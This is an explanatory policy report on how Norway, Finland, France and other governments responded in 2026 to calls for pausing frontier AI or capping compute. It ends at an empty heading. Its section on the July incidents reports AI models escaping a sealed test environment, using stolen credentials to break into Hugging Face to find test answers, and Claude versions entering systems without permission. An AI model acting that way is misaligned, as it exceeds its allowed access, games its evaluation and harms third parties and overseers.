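# Middle powers and Global South governments on pausing frontier AI and capping computing power

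## What a pause and a compute cap are, and what had been proposed by 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and lately some of the companies' own chiefs have argued for slowing or stopping this work. They fear that people could lose control of such systems, or that criminals and hostile states could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They direct their proposals mainly at the US and Chinese governments and the companies in those countries.

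Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead frontier AI, such as France, Canada, Japan and South Korea. India, Brazil, the Gulf states and the members of the African Union, among others, speak as part of the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Since September 2026, many of these governments have called for mandatory testing and human control of frontier AI, some of them in the Call for Control, a leaders' statement that Norway and Finland launched that month. These measures differ from a pause or a limit on computing power, though public debate tends to confuse them.

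### Four kinds of rule

A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed and usually temporary stop to training or developing AI systems above a stated level. The best-known call for one is an open letter from March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

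A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train an AI model, or on the hardware that anyone may hold. It has no end date unless lawmakers set one. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should hold more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 outside international monitoring.

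A compute threshold is also a number of FLOP, but training above it stays legal and only brings extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that uses more than that to train a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. South Korea's rules also include a compute threshold.

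A capability threshold triggers an agreed action once a model shows a stated level of dangerous ability, regardless of its FLOP count. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" tier, at which the company has promised to halt development until it has stronger safeguards. The weak point of this approach is that somebody has to judge when a model has reached the threshold. In July 2026, several outside experts believed that OpenAI's models might already have reached the critical tier, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

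Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A pause like the one proposed in 2023 would make the developer wait. Aguirre's cap would permanently forbid a run of that size but allow a smaller one immediately. The European threshold would let the run go ahead at once, with testing and paperwork. A capability threshold would require the developer to act only once tests found the dangerous ability, however small the run was.

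### Who a cap would bind

The effect of a cap depends on where the ceiling sits, and some arithmetic shows how much. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, manages about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a fair working figure. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP:

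- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 290 days

The same division for other clusters gives:

| Chips working on the run | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 990 years |
| 100 | about 79 years |
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 290 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

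The chip time alone for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, plausibly assuming that AI chips rent for two dollars an hour. A cap at that level would therefore constrain organisations that can keep ten thousand or more such chips on one job for most of a year. In 2026 those are mainly American and Chinese companies. Most other governments would give up little at home at first, but they would lose the chance to catch up later and would depend on Washington and Beijing to enforce the limit where the big clusters are.

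A cap on computing hardware applies more widely than a pause. It binds any country that hosts large data centres, whoever owns the machines, and a threshold of eight chips would put university laboratories and start-ups around the world under monitoring.

Any such number also goes out of date. A chip ten times as fast would cut every time in the table to a tenth, so a hardware limit has to count operations per second, not chips. Better training methods let developers train more capable models with the same FLOP, so a ceiling that kept out the most dangerous models in one year would allow equally dangerous ones a few years later unless someone lowered it. Inspectors would also have to watch for training runs split between several sites.

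### From the pause letter to the call to slow down

The 2023 letter, whose signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own. No leading laboratory stopped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He argued that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models were then too weak to act in the world or to deceive anyone in a way worth studying.

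In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement set no date or compute limit. Because the ban would cover a kind of system that did not yet exist, a government could support it without restricting any training run of 2025.

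On 4 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, because Claude was doing a growing share of the work. It also said that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Anthropic wanted "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, described this as preparation for a coordinated slowdown, which seems right. The headline of CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) went much further than the company had. According to the article, Anthropic thought a real pause would need several major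 companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system, citing the group's own research. If that research is right, the main reason for delay no longer holds, though the worry about misuse remains.

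In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the models had attacked a real company that was not part of the test. Amodei later wrote that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

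Within weeks of the break-in, staff at the companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signers, including Amodei. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

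Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, did ask for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable but equally unreliable group of AI agents could do. Within six to twelve months, he feared, such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that:

1. each frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
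2. companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way;
3. the United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan refers to middle powers only as "other democratic governments" and gives them no separate task.

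Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin noted that leaders at all three rival companies had agreed within 24 hours. He doubted that much would follow, because each company fears that the others will exploit any slowdown it makes alone, and because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. He attributed the choice of "pace" over "pause" to the industry's assumption that somebody will build the technology eventually, which makes an indefinite stop look impractical to people in the industry.

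By November Amodei was blunter, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might get there first and the benefits would be lost. To limit the speed of AI self-improvement, he proposed a law requiring developers to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much more delay a company will accept if its rivals must wait too. Supporters of a full stop thought the plan did not go far enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,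 compared it to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

### Washington's refusal

President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's September essay. He told reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance acknowledged risks but found it odd that companies were begging for regulation, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

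David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that companies frightened by their own models can slow down without anybody's permission, and that they also have reason to fear lawsuits if their products enable a damaging attack. That is a fair point about motives, but it does not answer the problem Martin described, that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged in mid-September that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

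On 29 September the White House offered a milder measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed and Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as self-regulation, with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and a vague reference to future laws. Three days later The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with its leader, Xi Jinping, although the White House had also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Any government considering a pause that autumn still knew that the country with the leading companies opposed one.

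### How to place a government's position

Governments have answered these proposals in very different terms, and a common scale makes the answers comparable.

| Position | What puts a government there |
|---|---|
| No statement found | No leader, minister, signed text or law that takes a view on limits to frontier AI has come to light. This is not opposition. |
| Rejects limits | A leader or minister argues against compulsory limits on frontier development. |
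| Backs testing and reporting | The government supports duties to test models, admit auditors or report incidents, while training continues. Compute thresholds belong here. |
| Backs action at capability thresholds | The government supports an agreed consequence, such as halting training or release, once a model shows a stated dangerous ability. |
| Backs a pause or cap | The government supports a stop to training above a stated level, or a legal ceiling on compute. |

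"Human control" can mean almost anything, so a government that asks for it goes beyond testing and reporting only if it also names a trigger and a consequence. A legal waiting period like Amodei's is closest to action at capability thresholds, because a model's abilities trigger it. Spending on data centres is evidence of a government's interests, but it is not a position on limits. When a government's statements conflict with what it has signed, both should be recorded, and a law or signed text carries more weight than a remark to reporters.

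An official position commits the government. It can be a statement by a serving head of state, head of government or minister, a text the government has signed, or a law. Statements by advisers, legislators and former leaders do not count because these people cannot bind the state. For the United States, statements by Trump and Vance count, but those by Sacks, an adviser, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", do not. The official US position in September 2026 was therefore "rejects limits", based on the president's statements. The accord does not change that, because the companies promised the audits and no law requires them.

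## Finland, Norway and the smaller states that asked for control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control, a joint appeal for tighter control of the most capable models, on 21 September 2026. The launch came eight days after President Trump dismissed the idea of slowing AI down, and at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when most national leaders are in New York. Twenty other leaders had already signed the appeal. Neither Norway nor Finland has a company that builds frontier models, and none of the leading companies is based in a country that signed at the launch.

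### Why Støre and Stubb launched it

Støre gave his main reason a few days before the launch. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, "we would have stepped in". Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay. Støre found it thought-provoking that the leaders of the three largest American AI companies were warning about their own firms. He said he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and expected to discuss it at the UN the following week. The same article quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

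Støre said in the same interview that he uses AI to work through large piles of documents and finds it a fantastically useful tool.

His arms comparison supports a stronger demand than the one he made. If an arms maker lost control of its product, a government would presumably stop production, at least until somebody understood what had gone wrong. Norway could do that at home, because the state owns half of Kongsberg, the country's largest arms maker, and licenses weapons exports, but it has no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI.

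When an interviewer for the broadcaster NRK asked what an appeal changes, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, did not dispute the doubt behind the question. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, since frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, published on launch day). So the appeal was in part a substitute for power that Norway lacks.

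*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, quotes Stubb as saying that people must be in the driver's seat and that the three ways to deal with AI are to compete, cooperate or withdraw ("vetäytyä"). He said the right one is to cooperate. In the Norwegian version that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quoted, the last option is to slow development down ("bremse utviklingen"). He therefore appears in Norwegian to consider a slowdown and prefer something else, while in Finnish he only declines to turn away from the technology. The Finnish text deserves more weight because it comes from his own office, so the remark is poor evidence that Finland opposes a slowdown.

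Støre came closest to asking for a pause. In the Finnish release he says that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. Taken literally, this means development has to slow if people start to lose control. But he did not say how anyone would recognise that this was happening, or who would then act.

### What the text asks for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is fewer than 250 words long. It opens with the benefits of AI, then gives two reasons for concern. The leaders write that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, a description that fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. They also cite warnings from prominent researchers and company chiefs that AI may advance faster than anyone can learn to manage its dangers.

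Some of those scientists and executives had asked for a slower pace. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes an assembly that issued a Rome Declaration in July. At its press conference, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz said that AI was "developing faster than humans can comprehend". The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed two weeks later. The leaders who signed the Call adopted this concern about speed, but none of their three requests addresses the pace of development.

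The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators sufficient access. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since only a legislature can make a test compulsory. The text also doesn't define sufficient access. Amodei had promised outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, but a company could also argue that a week with a finished model is enough.

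The larger weakness is that testing before deployment happens after the model is trained, so the request does not limit training. It may also come too late for the dangers the leaders had in mind. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and both were taking a test at the time. A company can also use a new model internally for months to help build the next one without ever deploying it to a customer, which is how recursive self-improvement would proceed. The leaders do not say what should happen when a model fails. A rule that let a company test a model, find it dangerous, publish the result and release it anyway would still meet the request as written.

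Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". The July break-in is a good argument for shared reports, since OpenAI might have learned sooner through a common channel that its own models were behind it.

Eight of the launch countries belong to the European Union, where the AI Act already requires tests and incident reports. For Kenya, Moldova or Kazakhstan, the new element is the promise of access, because few governments can examine a frontier model themselves. Most would have to trust an American company's own account or someone else's laboratory.

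The Call recommends that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The word "explore" commits no state to founding one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such proposals, inspects nuclear plants and can report violations to the UN Security Council. The body in the Call could convene states but would have no stated power to inspect, punish or stop anyone.

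Some coverage made the text sound stronger than it is. NRK's summary, taken from NTB, described a body that would summon states that cross the limits. In the English version, states meet to discuss a model that has crossed a threshold, and no state is accused of anything.

The text contains no request for a pause or a compute cap, and no mention of chips, FLOP, superintelligence or self-improvement. The closest it comes to a number is the capability threshold, and the leaders do not say which abilities would count.

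The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a condition that also bears on any future cap. A ceiling on hardware would be hard to reconcile with that, because it would bind a country planning its first large data centre as well as those that already have dozens. A ceiling on training runs would leave the leading companies with the models they have already trained. A pause is harder to judge. It would hold the front-runners in place while others caught up, but it would also delay whatever the next models could do for medicine or farming, for poorer countries as well as rich ones. The clause does not rule out a pause, but any signatory could cite it to object to a badly designed one.

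On the scale set out earlier, a government that signed the Call supports testing and reporting. The Call's thresholds bring it close to the next step, action at capability thresholds, but the only consequence of crossing one is a meeting. The signatories would not need a long new treaty to take that step. They would have to list the capabilities that count as thresholds and agree that a company may not continue while the states are meeting.

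### Who signed, and who did not

According to the Finnish release, 22 leaders from 20 countries were at the launch. There were more leaders than countries because Finland had both its president and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, there, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, represents no single country.

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic states | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (two leaders), Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
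| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas | Canada |

Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and a head of state or government signed for each of the other countries. No Latin American, Caribbean or South Asian country signed, nor did any Pacific island state. Among the Nordic and Baltic countries, Sweden and Lithuania did not sign.

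*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September. Brazil and South Korea were also absent. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had nonetheless said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20. Only the United States openly refused. The day after the launch, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

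The published totals differ, partly because the list grew and partly because people counted different things. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, which counts every signature as a country, including von der Leyen's for the Commission. Stanciuc gave 21 countries plus the Commission and may have counted Finland twice, though a late addition could also explain the figure. On 25 September, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), in the Turkish-language magazine Perspektif, put the total at 26 countries, which would be six more than the 20 at the launch.

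France and Austria joined after the launch. If Stanciuc's list of absentees was right, France joined on 22 September or later. The Finnish president's page invites further endorsements but lists only the original 22 names, and no known official list dates the later ones. The figure of 26 is therefore a press count, and the only total supported by a government document is the 20 countries of 21 September.

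The signatories are weaker than the absentees, but some have power of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government already uses export licences to keep those machines out of China. A group of states that wanted to cap computing hardware would start there, and would need Washington's cooperation because ASML depends on American parts. The Call does not address these export controls. The European signatories could also close a large market to AI companies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a stronger power than any the leaders requested in New York.

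### The critics

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, welcomed the leaders' efforts and found them too weak. Aguirre, its president, wrote on 24 September that calls for pacing and coordination were welcome, but that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to adopt:

- licences that make companies guarantee safety and control both before they develop a system and before they release it;
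- liability for the companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement;
- exclusion from the national market for companies that do not meet basic safety requirements.

Of these measures, the Call includes only the testing of finished models before release. The most important one it leaves out is the licence before development, which would let a government refuse a training run.

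Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, answered the Call four days later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel 2026). He said that heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone, and he described an international institution and on-site inspectors as "excellent first steps". He wanted countries to go further by pressing companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until researchers have found out how to make it safe, and by investing in hardware verification, technology that would let inspectors check what AI chips are doing. He thought such technology could make a deal between China and the United States possible. He also warned against a liability shield, a law protecting companies from lawsuits, which they might be given in return for accepting inspectors.

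Other critics went further. Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, reported under a headline in which critics warned of a sham solution.

The institute's complaint holds for some countries more than others. Norway cannot license a training run in California, but it can keep the resulting product out of Norway, so Aguirre's demand for market exclusion is really the means of enforcing his other three. The threat is weak coming from a country of five and a half million people, since the company would lose little and Norwegian hospitals and firms would lose a tool that their competitors have. It would be serious coming from the European Union acting together, and the AI Act already provides for something like it. Brakel's proposal on hardware suits small states better, because verification research costs little compared with a data centre and needs no permission from Washington. The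 Call's phrase "enable verification" will also mean nothing unless somebody pays for that research.

There is no known direct reply to the institute from the Norwegian or Finnish government. The closest to one is Micaelsen's remark on launch day that Norway has to use the diplomatic means it has. That explains why the leaders published an appeal, but not why the appeal asked for so little. One plausible reason is that the signatories included countries as different as Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which were unlikely to all sign a ban within days of its drafting.

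### What Norway and Finland did next

Norway's government spent the autumn working on a new AI safety strategy. In October, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that researchers were warning of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. His headline also included the doubts that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology and that Norway might fall even further behind. A small state that regulates early bears the burden alone if larger states do not follow.

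On 12 November Micaelsen signed a joint statement with Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six areas for possible cooperation. Two of them continue the Call. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing advanced systems, and the two governments would work for more compatible international rules, "including on advanced AI". But the first area is compute, where the ministers want to speed up cooperation on infrastructure and try out new AI hardware. Another is the joint development of AI for defence. The statement creates no legal obligations and sets no limit on training.

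Leaving a cap out of the Call fits Norway's wider interests. Cheap hydropower makes the country attractive for data centres, and in July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced one near Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips planned by the end of 2026. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, by the arithmetic in the first table above, or sooner with chips newer than the H100. A cap on hardware would apply in Narvik as well as in Texas. No Norwegian minister has given this as a reason for the omission, and it would be wrong to treat it as one, but Norway has more to lose from a cap than its lack of an AI company suggests.

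Finland also backed the Paris Call in November, and Stubb joined the meeting by video. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, described the call as a pledge to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to alert others when something goes seriously wrong. Both measures were among Finland's requests in September, but this time companies also made the pledge.

### Did any smaller state ask for a halt?

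No smaller state outside Africa and the Gulf is known to have officially requested a halt, a moratorium or a compute cap on frontier AI during the UN General Debate (the annual round of leaders' speeches) or in the weeks after it. The Future of Life Institute's two statements offer some support for this, because the institute campaigns for such measures and had good reason to publicize any government that endorsed them. Aguirre mentioned Stubb and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as leaders who pressed for stronger controls, but neither he nor Brakel named a government that wanted a halt.

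The strongest language of the season came from UN officials. António Guterres, the secretary-general, used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further and, according to Brakel, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. These statements don't bind any member state, but a government in New York that week could have cited them to justify a stronger position.

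Ireland has unusual influence for a smaller signatory because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic run much of their European business from Dublin, and because it holds the rotating presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2026. Iceland sells cheap renewable power to data centres, so its interests resemble Norway's on a smaller scale. Singapore has focused on bringing the United States and China together. In 2025 its government hosted the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research whose contributors included American and Chinese scientists. The Consensus does not address limits on AI. The signed Call is the clearest official position available for all three countries.

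Before it joined, Austria used firmer legal language than "explore". At a UN conference in Geneva in July, State Secretary Alexander Pröll, standing in for the chancellor, said that AI needed "a binding international framework" (APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026)). But "binding" describes the legal form of the rules. Pröll emphasized how people use AI and the protection of children, and he proposed no limit on what companies may train.

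Austria has since tried to host a UN centre for AI, which Chancellor Christian Stocker wants in Vienna, already home to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Süleyman Zorba, the digital spokesman of the opposition Greens, supported the location but said the government should first set up the national AI supervisor that the AI Act requires, which by his count was more than a year late (APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026)). His objection is fair to any signatory that asks for global oversight before completing its own. Like Norway, Austria wants more compute as well as more oversight. In November Pröll presented a national AI agenda with 15 fields of action, including the Vienna centre and a European community for sharing computing power, and promised a full strategy in the first half of 2027 (APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026)).

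Several smaller states use the word "moratorium" about AI, or ask for a ban, but they are referring to weapons. The Holy See, which has observer status at the UN, has asked for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until a treaty prohibits them. In his 2024 World Day of Peace message, Pope Francis also called for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI in general, but he did not propose a cap. The Caribbean Community, to which Barbados belongs, adopted a declaration in 2023 in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Calls for a weapons ban do not count as support for a pause on frontier AI, because a company could comply fully with such a ban and still train a model of any size.

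For Barbados and its neighbours, and for the Pacific island states, no official view on limits to frontier models has come to light.

| Government | Evidence | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Launched the Call; Støre wants a pace that keeps control | Backs testing and reporting |
| Finland | Launched the Call; backed the Paris Call | Backs testing and reporting |
| Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore | Signed the Call at launch | Backs testing and reporting |
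| Austria | Asked for a binding framework in July; joined the Call after the launch | Backs testing and reporting |
| Holy See | Wants an AI treaty and a moratorium on autonomous weapons | No statement found on frontier limits |
| Barbados and other Caribbean states | Regional declaration on autonomous weapons | No statement found on frontier limits |
| Pacific island states | None | No statement found |

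## France: from an investment summit to the Paris Call

France did not sign the Call for Control when Støre and Stubb launched it. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, the autumn's other joint text. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and the developers that signed promised to be able to shut down a model even during training. Three years earlier, the French government had tried to keep binding duties on such developers out of European law.

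### Mistral and the AI Act

On 1 November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain, France joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. That month, as EU negotiators were settling the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the risk lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself.

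The French interest at stake was Mistral, a Paris start-up that former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded that spring. Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, advised the company, held shares in it and argued publicly against strict rules. In December Macron said in Toulouse that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

France got part of what it wanted. The final Act binds developers, but the heaviest duties start at 10^25 FLOP. By the arithmetic in the first table, a company with 1,000 H100 chips would need more than nine months to reach that figure, so Mistral's 2023 models fell well below it. France accepted the law in February 2024. Its position during the negotiations counts as "rejects limits" because it argued against compulsory duties on developers. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister at the time, was foreign minister by 2026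 and brought the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic before the UN Security Council.

### The summit of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, treats the change of name as the main shift, since "action" meant getting people and companies to adopt AI. Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity to investors with the phrase "plug, baby, plug". He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund.

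The organisers gave AI risk little space in the programme. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, experts presented emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at sessions that participating organisations had hurriedly arranged. The new International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was given a back room. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. That remark was not a government position, but the French hosts chose the programme.

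The final statement followed the same line. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* found nothing concrete in it about AI risks and no mention of the safety report. The physicist Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that it ignored what governments had agreed at Bletchley. Britain declined to sign, partly because it found too little in the text on national security. The United States also declined, for a different reason. Vice President Vance warned other governments at the summit against regulations that "tighten screws" on American technology companies, as the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* recounts.

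France had not dropped testing altogether. Days before the summit it set up a national institute for evaluating AI, though without staff or legal status of its own. The summit statement also included a strong call to avoid market concentration and emphasized each country's sovereignty over AI, according to a commentary on eTrade for all, a UN-backed portal on digital trade. Macron returned to this theme in 2026. A government that mainly fears control by a few foreign companies will want more laboratories, including its own, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on everyone's computing power.

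### Evian and the Security Council

When France chaired the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, Macron invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral to join the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the summit as partner countries. The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of them on protecting children online, and discussed sharing reports of AI incidents. They did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, although their ministers had updated its reporting rules only weeks before. No remark by Macron at Evian about a pause or a cap has come to light.

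The July break-in at Hugging Face gave France a more direct stake, because three Frenchmen founded the company and Barrot describes it as Franco-American. Barrot used France's presidency of the UN Security Council in September to call a meeting on AI for the 23rd. He gave his reasons in an essay that Puel (2026) presented in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*. Barrot cited the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, and versions of Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code under false identities. Both developers had promised to secure their models better. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every such incident.

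Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined by video. In the essay, Barrot called the meeting the first step in an international regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible". The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state, so in principle it could order a halt. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, and Trump had rejected international rules for AI the day before. France could still get testimony from the Council, but no resolution is known to have followed.

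Macron gave his own view two days later in Paris, beside Pope Leo XIV. He asked for an international organisation that would keep the most capable models from ending up in a few hands, and warned that rapid advances could lead people to lose control (Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), which carried the AFP report). Spreading the technology more widely would make it less concentrated, but would probably increase the risk of losing control, because more laboratories could build something dangerous. An international body could in theory address both worries by giving many countries access to models while inspecting the few places that train them. Macron did not say what powers it should have.

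Macron's domestic rival Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said Macron had made the right choice. Another rival, the Socialist leader Olivier Faure, called for yearly meetings of leaders and experts, modelled on the climate talks, and a French authority that would test AI systems before sale as the medicines agency tests drugs. This authority would be a licensing body, which goes further than the government's proposals.

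### A late signature, and no word on a pause

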